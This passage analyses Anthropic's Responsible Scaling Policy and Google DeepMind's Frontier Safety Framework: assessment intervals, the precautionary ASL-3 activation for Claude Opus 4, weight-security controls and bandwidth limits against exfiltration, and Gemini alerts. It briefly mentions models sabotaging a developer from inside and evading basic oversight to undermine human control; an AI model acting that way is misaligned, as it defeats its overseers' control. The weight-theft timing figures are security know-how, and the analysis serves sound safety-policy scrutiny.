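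Because effective compute now covered only pretraining, a model could also gain almost 4x from pretraining and almost six months of better elicitation before anyone had to assess it again. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining had been worth 3x a year, or about 1.7x in six months. Together, these gains could multiply to nearly 7x between assessments, more than the old 6x buffer would have covered. With the old three-month interval, the figure would have been about 5.3x.

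In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving it. This required four things:

- an account of who might cause harm with the model, and how;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- elicitation comparable to what a realistic attacker could manage, on a version of the model without safety training, since the attacker might have stolen the weights;
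- an informal forecast of how the results would change before the next round.

The allowance for future improvement replaced the buffer. It covered the possibility that someone would steal the model in the months after testing and improve it, though Anthropic admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate.

Anthropic was to finish the tests and make a decision "ideally" within about a month of reaching the trigger. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made that decision. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed it, moving up to the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model didn't need ASL-4. Anthropic expected there might be a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. Claude Opus 4 was the first such case, in May 2025.

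The biggest improvement over version 1.0 was the treatment of unclear results. An ambiguous result below the alarm score left security unchanged under the old rule but could require an upgrade under the new one. Anthropic could not measure how far a model was from a threshold, so it made sense to require an argument that the model was far from it and to raise security when that argument failed.

The new rule also left more to judgement. The outside critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and that the chief executive and one officer decided the outcome without strong outside auditing. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* accepted six months as reasonable for the time being. As models became more dangerous, it favoured testing the final model before release over relying on results that might be six months old,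 but it acknowledged that such tests delay releases and tempt companies to rush them. Google DeepMind wrote similar intervals into its policy.

### When the stronger security is not ready

Anthropic could decide that a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was in place. Section 6.2 of version 2.0, which Anthropic kept in version 2.2, covered this case. Anthropic promised to act "promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the full safeguards were ready, but it set no deadline.

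Anthropic could start with interim measures that gave the same assurance as the full standard but were quicker or simpler to implement. Its example for security was to store the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. This suits a finished model that the company can do without for a while. It is less useful for a model already serving customers, because the servers that handle their requests also need copies of the weights.

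If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare. Deletion does nothing about a copy that somebody has already stolen. It also wastes everything the company spent on the training run, so whoever judges whether an interim measure is good enough will be under pressure to approve it. Anthropic required its chief executive and responsible scaling officer to approve interim measures and to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy.

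Under the last part of section 6.2, while Anthropic lacked the security that one model required, it would not train another with comparable or greater capabilities, which it defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. It would monitor each new model during pretraining and pause training if the model reached that level. The pause would last until Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that it was sufficient for the new model.

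Anthropic could resume training once the required security was in place, even if it had not finished the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, such as stronger protection against users who try to get dangerous help. This is reasonable, since the public can't misuse a model that is still in training unless somebody steals or leaks it.

### A run that grows tenfold in 90 days

To see how these rules work together, suppose a 90-day run uses the same amount of compute every day, follows a fixed recipe, and ends at 10x the effective compute of its predecessor, which Anthropic has fully assessed. On day *d*, the new model has reached *d*/9 times its predecessor's effective compute. Real runs are less regular, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance might not rise in step with compute in the middle of a run.

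| Day | Effective compute (predecessor = 1x) | What version 2.2 called for |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1x | A pause, if the predecessor needs ASL-3 security and Anthropic doesn't have it yet |
| 36 | 4x | A comprehensive assessment |
| 66 | 7.3x | A decision, ideally by now |
| 90 | 10x | The run ends |

The table assumes that Anthropic begins the assessment in the middle of the run. Version 1.0 explicitly required this. Version 2.2 omits that wording but suggests the same timing, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining and counted the month from the moment a model reached the trigger. If Anthropic waited for the finished model, the decision would fall on day 120.

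If the predecessor needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic is still building, the run pauses on day 9, so no checkpoint more capable than the predecessor exists under the old security. The predecessor still depends on interim measures. The pause prevents the problem in the earlier example, where a company's upgrades arrived a generation late. It also gives Anthropic a good reason to finish the upgrade before the next run, since every day of delay after day 9 leaves an expensive cluster idle.

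The rule works much less well for the first model to cross a threshold. If Anthropic has shown that the predecessor is far enough below it, there is no reason to pause on day 9 and training continues. The result then depends on when the new model crosses the threshold:

| Threshold crossed at | Day | Position when the decision comes on day 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27 | The capability has existed for 39 days |
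| 5x | 45 | The capability has existed for 21 days, though the checkpoint from day 36 doesn't have it |
| 8x | 72 | The capability doesn't exist yet |

If Anthropic can't rule out the capability on day 66, it must pause the run because the model is already well past the tested checkpoint. If the threshold is at 8x, this pause prevents the capability from appearing. At 3x or 5x, the pause comes too late to do so, and the weights remain exposed until interim measures or the full upgrade is in place. With the 180-day upgrade from the earlier example, the full standard would be met on day 246.

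A mistaken clearance on day 66 would be worse. The finished model has only 2.5x the effective compute of the checkpoint tested on day 36, so it doesn't reach the 4x trigger again. If the threshold is at 8x, the model crosses it on day 72. Unless the responsible scaling officer orders another assessment, none is due until the six-month condition is met, around day 216. The officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x if a model was just below a threshold, but only if the tests showed how close it was. The forecast that was supposed to cover growth after the test was informal.

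The old 6x buffer would not have been enough in a run this fast. If the predecessor had been just below the alarm level, the threshold would have been at 6x, which the new model reaches on day 54. Testers who started on day 36 would have had 18 days rather than a month.

Testing more often helps a little. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher levels might require tests at every doubling of effective compute. In this example, the first test would then start on day 18 and lead to a decision on day 48. For a threshold at 3x, that cuts the delay between crossing the threshold and knowing it from 39 days to 21. Pausing the run during each test would keep the model from becoming more capable in the meantime, but leaving the chips idle for a month is expensive. And if a capability appeared at 3x, a pause on day 36 would still come nine days after it.

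To protect that model from the start, Anthropic would have to rely on a forecast and begin its 180-day upgrade 153 days before the run. Version 1.0 called for an internal forecast before every training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. But this forecast was meant only to inform people such as executives and the board. Anthropic did not have to start the upgrade even if it forecast that the next model would probably reach ASL-3.

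## Claude Opus 4: stronger security applied while the result was unknown

In February 2025 Anthropic forecast that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them when it released that model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, and said the same day that it didn't know whether the model needed that much protection. This was Anthropic's first precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards to a model that nobody has shown to cross that threshold.

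### The plan and the forecast

The preparations began well before that forecast. On 15 October 2024, along with version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic published a list of 17 kinds of security measure it planned for ASL-3. Staff would have no standing access to the weights. To get temporary access, they would need a hardware key, a reason and a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly, and company devices would run only approved software. Decoys, including fake model weights, would help expose intruders.

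Anthropic described the plan as non-binding and gave no dates. It said many of the measures were already in place, but not which ones. So the work began before October 2024, but outsiders can't tell how long before. The approval rule goes back at least to July 2023, when Anthropic discussed it in a post on securing frontier models.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, in February 2025. It had tested six snapshots of the model, from an early version with little fine-tuning to the final one. Based on the highest scores that any of them achieved, it concluded that the model was far enough below the thresholds to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved in every area of concern and had given people some help in trials that stood in for weapons work. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model would need ASL-3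 safeguards, and significant progress towards having them ready.

After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established a need for them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons: Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections might be required, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to correct and refine them. Anthropic was acting on an earlier model's results, although its policy did not require it to.

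These dates also give some evidence about lead time, since a little over seven months passed between the published plan and the activation. If the last controls started operating shortly before the launch, a company that already had many of the measures took seven months or more to finish the rest.

### What Anthropic could not rule out

The threshold was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined it as "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background. The baseline is what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

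In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic worded the threshold slightly differently, so that help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon is enough to meet it. The difference matters for a model that is strong at some of these stages and weak at others, as Opus 4 turned out to be.

Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. If a model does badly enough on a rule-out evaluation, the company can conclude that it is below the threshold. A rule-in evaluation aims to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It has a higher bar and takes much more work, usually including trials with human participants. For Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, Anthropic concentrated on ruling capabilities out.

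In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports an average score of 25% for the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The "uplift" is each model's score divided by the control group's.

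Anthropic also used two long virology tasks, in which a model worked through the steps of acquiring a virus using software tools. The table shows the main results.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise | Up to 2.8x: acceptable risk; 5x or more: significant added risk | 1.70x | 2.53x |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 55% | 83% |
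| Virology task 2 | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 answered at least as well as experts | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8x, so the risk was acceptable on a literal reading, but Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8x to rule out CBRN-3. That was sensible, because the groups were small and each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the control group's true average were 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would be 2.86x.

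The trial could clear Opus 4 or leave the question open, but it probably could not show that the model had crossed the threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4x, short of the 5x line. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it, because the largest possible gap was 75 points.

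Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on the first virology task. The scores count the best of five attempts, which overstates the model's usefulness to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The finished model also scored higher on this task than the versions without safety training that Anthropic had tested, so a developer relying only on those versions would have underestimated the model it was about to release.

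Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Several outside partners reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons.

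Other results suggested that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18, although Anthropic thought the human grading of this test was unreliable. All participants in the planning exercise made critical mistakes, as did both models in the sessions with Deloitte, and these mistakes would have stopped many real attackers. A written plan also doesn't test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence. Anthropic could not show from this mixed evidence that the model was below the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had passed the threshold, as its policy required.

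### The model that stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Deloitte found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic therefore concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the ASL-3 protections it applied to Opus 4.

That conclusion is less certain than the one about Opus 4. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. The company noted that the model remained below the rule-in line, but that does not rule the capability out. Participants in the planning exercise used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Sonnet 4's 1.70x result also depends on the same noisy control group, and would be 2.8x if that group's true average were 15%, which is within the reported margin. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change the decision.

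Sonnet 4 may well have been below the threshold, since it appeared weaker than Opus 4 in most comparisons. But a rule to upgrade security unless the company can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold is only as strict as the company's standard for ruling it out, and Anthropic applied a looser standard to Sonnet 4 than was appropriate for its virology tasks.

Some tests had also stopped being useful. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Anthropic used the human expert average of 22.1% as the cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded it, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to clear a new model. As models pass the easier tests, a developer has fewer ways to rule out dangerous capabilities, and precautionary activation becomes more likely even if the developer never proves that a model is dangerous.

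### The security that came with the launch

Anthropic's security target was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The target covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically and the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would add little to what the excluded attackers could already do.

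To meet the target, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights must now authenticate with a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore still lacks the second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

Software allowlisting protects laptops and other devices by blocking any program that isn't on an approved list, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising harmful programs. Anthropic also required additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and cryptographic signatures that show who made each change. Cloud partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, since a copy on a partner's servers is as useful to a thief as one on Anthropic's own.

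Staffing is a rough measure of the effort. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its employees, and 5.2% worked in security or related roles at the time of the launch. That is near the bottom of the range, and the figure depends on which roles count as related.

Anthropic said that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect and that it still had to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An upgrade is complete only when it covers every copy of the weights, so exceptions affect the date of completion. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were or when it would remove them. Outside auditors had examined the initial design and suggested improvements, but the company published no independent assessment of how well the controls worked once implemented.

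### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most unusual control was a limit on outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are much larger than the text a model sends to its users, a limit can make copying them very slow and still leave room for much ordinary traffic.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (this figure and the rates below are invented). At 10 megabytes per second, a thief needs 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to copy them. If the defender cuts the rate to 100 kilobytes per second, the same theft takes 20 million seconds, or about 231 days.

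| | 10 MB/s | 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 2 terabytes | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| Compressed to a quarter of the size | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Full copy over ten separate routes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A theft at the higher rate can start on a Friday evening and finish by Monday morning, while the lower rate gives the defender months to notice a machine that keeps sending data at its limit.

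In the lower rows, a thief who can compress the weights before sending them needs only a quarter of the time, and one who finds ten routes with separate limits needs a tenth. The limit therefore has to apply to the total leaving the secure area through all exits. It does not stop someone from carrying out a disk. It also only slows copying, which is of no use unless somebody is watching. The SolarWinds intruders had 14 months of undetected access, long enough to finish even the 231-day copy.

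Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not publish the rates. It expected to reach a point "over time" where even an attacker already deep in its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, which implies that it had not reached that point in May 2025. Setting the limits had an immediate benefit because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also saw the limits as preparation for possibly having to keep weights on networks with no outside connection one day.

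### The amendment eight days before the launch

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. Until then, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. A footnote defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, as describing anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore no longer covered an engineer with such access who decided on his own to steal the weights.

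Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and explained it in the policy's changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the company thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal the weights to significantly affect the level of risk. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applied to another threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic wrote that the main danger at that threshold was a system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

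The timing drew criticism as soon as Anthropic announced the activation. A commenter on Lovely's article wrote that the company had quietly weakened its security requirements about a week earlier, and Lovely agreed that this was a more significant retreat than the one he had reported. Critics suspected that Anthropic had weakened the requirements because it would soon have to meet them.

The argument itself also has problems. A single employee could steal a model, and publishing it would give anyone access to a copy without safeguards. Anthropic's report on the activation described stolen weights as a route to the "persistent and unfettered access" at the centre of the company's threat model. Theft may still be less likely than a jailbreak, but developers can't recall a stolen model the way they can fix a jailbreak.

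It is also unclear how many people the change affects, because Anthropic has not said how many employees can request access or exactly what counts as a system that processes weights. If most technical staff qualify, the exclusion is large. It also affects protection against attackers the standard still covers, such as criminal hackers, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic kept the requirement for a second approval, which helps against both hackers and dishonest engineers. The amendment reduced what the controls together had to achieve, but it removed no control that Anthropic is known to have had.

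It is uncertain whether Anthropic complied with its own policy before 14 May. Once it could not rule out CBRN-3, it needed either the full ASL-3 security or interim measures that gave the same assurance. If this happened before the amendment, the broader standard applied. Anthropic may have met that standard and then dropped a part that was expensive to maintain, kept the weights in an isolated network in the meantime, or fallen short. If it made the formal decision only after 14 May, it did so in the eight days before the launch. Anthropic has not published the date of that decision.

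The added risk for Opus 4 was probably small, given how doubtful it was that the model had the capability. The larger problem is that a developer can get the higher level "in operation" either by building more security or by requiring less of it. Anthropic publishes its changes and its reasons, so the public could see that it had changed the definition, but not whether added security or the reduced requirement had made the launch date possible.

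### How early the activation was

Anthropic acted before it had proof, but it announced the higher level with the launch, when the weights already existed. The public record of what was known and what was protected on each date is thin:

| Date | What Anthropic had said about capability | What is public about security |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Current models belong at ASL-2 | A plan for ASL-3, with many measures already in place |
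| February 2025 | The next model may well need ASL-3 | ASL-2, with progress towards ASL-3 |
| March to mid-May 2025, while Opus 4 was in training or testing | Nothing yet about Opus 4 | No dates for any new control |
| 14 May 2025 | Nothing yet about Opus 4 | A narrower ASL-3 standard; ASL-2 still the stated minimum for all current models |
| 22 May 2025 | CBRN-3 can't be ruled out for Opus 4 | ASL-3 activated |

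Opus 4's training data included web pages from as late as March 2025, so at least part of the training took place in that month or later. Anthropic tested the model during training, running its evaluations on several snapshots, some of them without safety training. A thief would most want those copies, because they have no refusals to remove. The contractors in the planning exercise used a model without safety training through Anthropic's own website, so some server had to hold a copy.

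Anthropic didn't say when the approval system, the allowlisting or the bandwidth limits began to cover those snapshots, or whether it used interim measures. Many of the ASL-3 measures were already in place in 2024, so the snapshots may have had almost full ASL-3 protection from the first day of training. They may equally have spent weeks under little more than ASL-2, a standard meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. If Opus 4 did have the dangerous capability, the exposure window lasted anywhere from zero to some months.

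The early start still made a large difference. If Anthropic had begun only when it published its doubts on 22 May, and the upgrade had taken as long as it actually did from plan to activation, the work would have finished in late December. The company would have had to hold the model back for those seven months, find interim measures that worked for a model with customers, or serve it from data centres that lacked the required security. Because it acted on the earlier model's results, it had the safeguards ready when copies of the weights were about to spread to many more servers.

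Most of these controls protect more than one model. Allowing only approved software on a laptop helps protect any weights its owner works with, so Sonnet 4 presumably benefited too, although it was formally at ASL-2. Anthropic also had a reason to upgrade under its policy, because it aimed to be at or near ASL-3 security by the time a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Opus 4 passed only one of the two tests for that ability.

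### What happened to the open question

At launch, Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model was found to be below the threshold. The company's public log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, contains no finding on whether the model crossed the threshold and no notice that the protections were withdrawn. In a later post about biological risk, Anthropic still called activating the protections a precautionary decision.

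Anthropic had little reason to find out whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A rule-in evaluation is expensive, and by August 2025 the company had replaced Opus 4 with the stronger Opus 4.1. Even if Anthropic had shown that Opus 4 was safe, it would still have needed the controls for Opus 4.1. Without a result, nobody can say whether the precaution was necessary, so the case provides no evidence about how often Anthropic's warnings are right.

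Later in 2025, Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. Anthropic had judged the previous model in the mid-sized Sonnet line to be far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran tests to rule out the need for ASL-4, along with some additional automated tests for ASL-3.

By then ASL-4 was the next level to prepare for, and Anthropic had not specified what that level would require. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Lovely pointed out on launch day that it hadn't, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of those thresholds. Version 2.2 says that ASL-4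 security should protect against theft by states, but it leaves the details of the ASL-4 standards to a future update. Anthropic had been able to prepare for Opus 4 because, seven months before the launch, it had written down what ASL-3 security would involve. In May 2025 it had no comparable public plan for ASL-4, whose security would take longer to build.

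## Google DeepMind: warnings set below the threshold

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes the Gemini models, published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. The framework calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to cause harm in those ways. The first version had seven CCLs, covering autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

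Google runs "early warning evaluations", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A high enough result, which Google later called the alert threshold, means that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. An alert is meant to give Google time to prepare and is not a finding that the model is dangerous. Its value depends on how early it comes and what Google then does.

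### A buffer as wide as the gap between tests

Google aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to trigger a warning before a model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a critical capability level (CCL).

Anthropic's buffer was also 6x, but its tests were only 4x apart. Let *T* again be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A model tested just below *T*/6 raises no alert, and Google's next test comes after effective compute has grown sixfold, when the model is just below *T* and almost no margin remains. Anthropic's schedule would have left a margin of 1.5x at the next test. Almost three months of better fine-tuning could also accumulate between tests, which might take the model past the threshold.

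In the earlier example of a run that grows tenfold in 90 days, a model crosses a threshold at 6x on day 54, and Google's test would start the same day. If testing takes a month, the result arrives on day 84, six days before the run ends. This is the worst case, and a model that starts closer to the threshold would already have triggered an alert. But the buffer covers only the time between tests, not the time needed to run them or to build better security.

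Google planned for an alert that came before its security mitigations were ready. It would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols, so that models "will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations". This rightly puts security in place before the capability exists. Adding protocols was a weaker option than a hold, because Google's example was a more precise test. Such a test may show that the first alert was premature, but training can continue while Google runs it.

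Version 1.0 also didn't define "appropriate". Google described five levels of security, from industry-standard controls to specialised hardware that prevents people from accessing the weights, but left matching these levels to the CCLs for later versions. A company has to decide which security measures to build before it can start an upgrade in response to an alert.

### From fixed intervals to "where appropriate"

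Google has revised the framework three times. The wording on timing became looser, while the security levels became more specific.

| Version | When Google tests | What happens to security, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Aims for every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Google holds work or adds protocols so that models "will not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations" |
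| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly" | A response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" |
| 3.0, September 2025 | For a new model's first external release, and again after a material gain in ability | Google applies mitigations "where appropriate, before CCLs are reached" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Before the first external release, with lighter checks after later rounds of training | Google applies mitigations "where appropriate, before T/CCLs are reached" |

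The "T" stands for the tracked capability levels that Google added in version 3.1.

Google DeepMind (2025) first matched security levels to thresholds in version 2.0. It recommended RAND's SL2 for the CCLs on hacking and on CBRN weapons, and higher levels for those on AI research. It considered SL2 enough for CBRN because such a model would most help people with few resources, who are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, which would give those people access to the model.

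The same version dropped the numerical intervals and made the hold something a response plan "may" include. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the sentence about a hold. Version 1.0 tied testing to a model's growth, which would call for tests during a long training run, but version 3.0 ties the main assessment to release. Google still does parts of the assessment throughout development, but it doesn't say which parts must happen before a checkpoint can become dangerous.

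Google's statement that it applies mitigations before CCLs are reached is better read as a description of current practice than as a promise to secure weights early. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, says, "We continue to apply safety and security mitigations before specific CCL thresholds are reached". The framework also uses the present tense, and adds "where appropriate" without saying who decides or what would make early security inappropriate. Google could leave a model's security unchanged until the model reached a CCL and still comply with that wording. The description is probably accurate, since Google has ordinary security for all its models.

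The criteria for accepting risk contain a firmer rule. Once a model reaches a CCL, Google accepts its further development only if the weights have the recommended security or Google judges the existing security adequate for another reason. Safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until external release, but the security condition applies to further development as well. Version 3.0 gave these criteria only as examples of what might make the risk acceptable. Version 3.1 dropped the words "for example", which makes the rule somewhat stricter. The rule still takes effect after the assessment has found that the model reached the CCL, when the weights already exist.

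Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also states that specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached", because Google can't always anticipate what future models will need. That is reasonable for a software control that takes a week to switch on, but it doesn't work for secure buildings or new chips, which a developer has to order years ahead.

### Tracked levels and Security Level 2+

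A tracked capability level (TCL) marks a risk of harm that is "significant" but not "severe". There are two:

- *CBRN.* A model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. The CCL covers the same people and scenarios but requires severe harm.
- *Stealth and situational awareness.* A model reaches this level if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

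Unlike an alert threshold, which means that a model may soon reach a CCL, a TCL is a separate threshold with a lower level of harm and its own response. At the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the CBRN level, it assesses and tests its safeguards against misuse before external release.

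Neither TCL has a recommended security level. For both, Google can continue if it judges the existing security adequate. A lower trigger therefore leads to an earlier discussion about security, but not necessarily to an earlier upgrade.

In version 3.1, Google raised its recommendation for the misuse CCLs from SL2 to a new standard, Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, simulated attacks by skilled opponents, active searches for intruders, and staff who can respond at any hour. RAND designed SL3 for much the same attackers. Measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone are reserved for Google's own Security Level 3, which it recommends only for AI research. Anthropic had required a second person's approval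 for Claude Opus 4, so Google's standard for a similar CBRN threshold is weaker on this point.

Whether an earlier warning buys enough time depends on how far below the threshold it comes. If effective compute keeps growing at the 35x a year that Anthropic estimated, a warning that gives *L* months' notice would have to come when a model still needed 35^(*L*/12) times more effective compute to reach the threshold:

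| Time the upgrade takes | Effective compute still needed at the warning |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4x |
| 7 months | 8x |
| 12 months | 35x |
| 24 months | 1,225x |

Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months after publishing its plan for it. The margins assume that a company notices the warning immediately. If its tests are 6x apart, the margins have to be six times larger, so a seven-month upgrade needs 48x instead of 8x.

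Google has not said how much effective compute separates a TCL from a CCL, and it describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. That margin might be enough for a company that already has most of Security Level 2+, but it would not be enough for one starting a long construction project. The upgrade to SL4 would take the longest. Google ties that upgrade to its threshold for automating AI research, and the stealth level measures something too different to warn reliably that a model is nearing that threshold.

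This matters less if Google already protects every model at the level its CCLs require. Google writes that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended baseline. If it kept all its weights at Security Level 2+ from the first checkpoint, it would have no exposure window for the misuse CCLs by its own standard, however late it ran its tests. But the framework doesn't say what security level Gemini's weights have now, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower triggers change how the weights are protected.

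### The Gemini models that raised alerts

Several Gemini models have triggered alerts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results for the first three models below, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, gives those for the last.

| Model | Domain | What Google found | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking | Alert | No |
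| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Hacking | Alert | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Alert; at first Google could not rule out the CCL | No, after further analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hacking | Alert; 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, but 0 of 13 in a newer set | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN | No alert under the revised framework | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking | Alert | No |

The hacking alert worked as an early warning, since it came at least three models before any reported crossing. That lead time could be useful if Google spent it on security. The scores also explain why Google didn't treat the alert as a crossing. Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the old challenges, so they could no longer show that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but it completed none of the new ones from start to finish.

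The CBRN case is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think raised an alert and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro did better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about as well on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google had redefined the CCL between the two models. Version 2.0 covered models that could significantly assist a poorly resourced actor and substantially increase the ability to cause a mass-casualty event, while version 3.0 covers models whose help would add expected harm "at severe scale".

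There are good reasons for that change. Experts who questioned Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved people time and left out details they would need, and a high quiz score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Google also kept its CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution. Still, when the definition changes between two models, outsiders can't use the alerts to judge how quickly Gemini is approaching the threshold. Version 3.1 also allows Google to update an alert threshold if the model is still distant from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable. That is sensible after a false alarm, but a company could also keep raising the alert threshold as its models improved.

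In assessing Gemini 3 Pro's effect on real-world skill, Google considered preliminary results from a trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, but the Gemini model in that trial was the older 2.5 Pro. Google ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then checked that the final version was not materially more capable and ran only limited extra tests on it.

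The doubt about Deep Think resembles Anthropic's doubt about Claude Opus 4. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model to reflect this and will "mitigate accordingly". This amounts to precautionary activation. But neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 of the framework states that rule for the misuse CCLs, so Google could change this reported practice without revising its policy.

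Google's summary of these alerts gives no security level for the weights. Google promises only to continue deploying "mitigations", which in its framework means both weight security and safeguards for users. The summary also omits the dates when the doubt about Deep Think began and ended. Google then recommended SL2 for both domains. Thiergart had guessed that most leading laboratories were just completing that level in 2025. If Google already had it, even a confirmed crossing would have required no upgrade. Google raised the recommendation to Security Level 2+ five months after the Gemini 3 Pro report.

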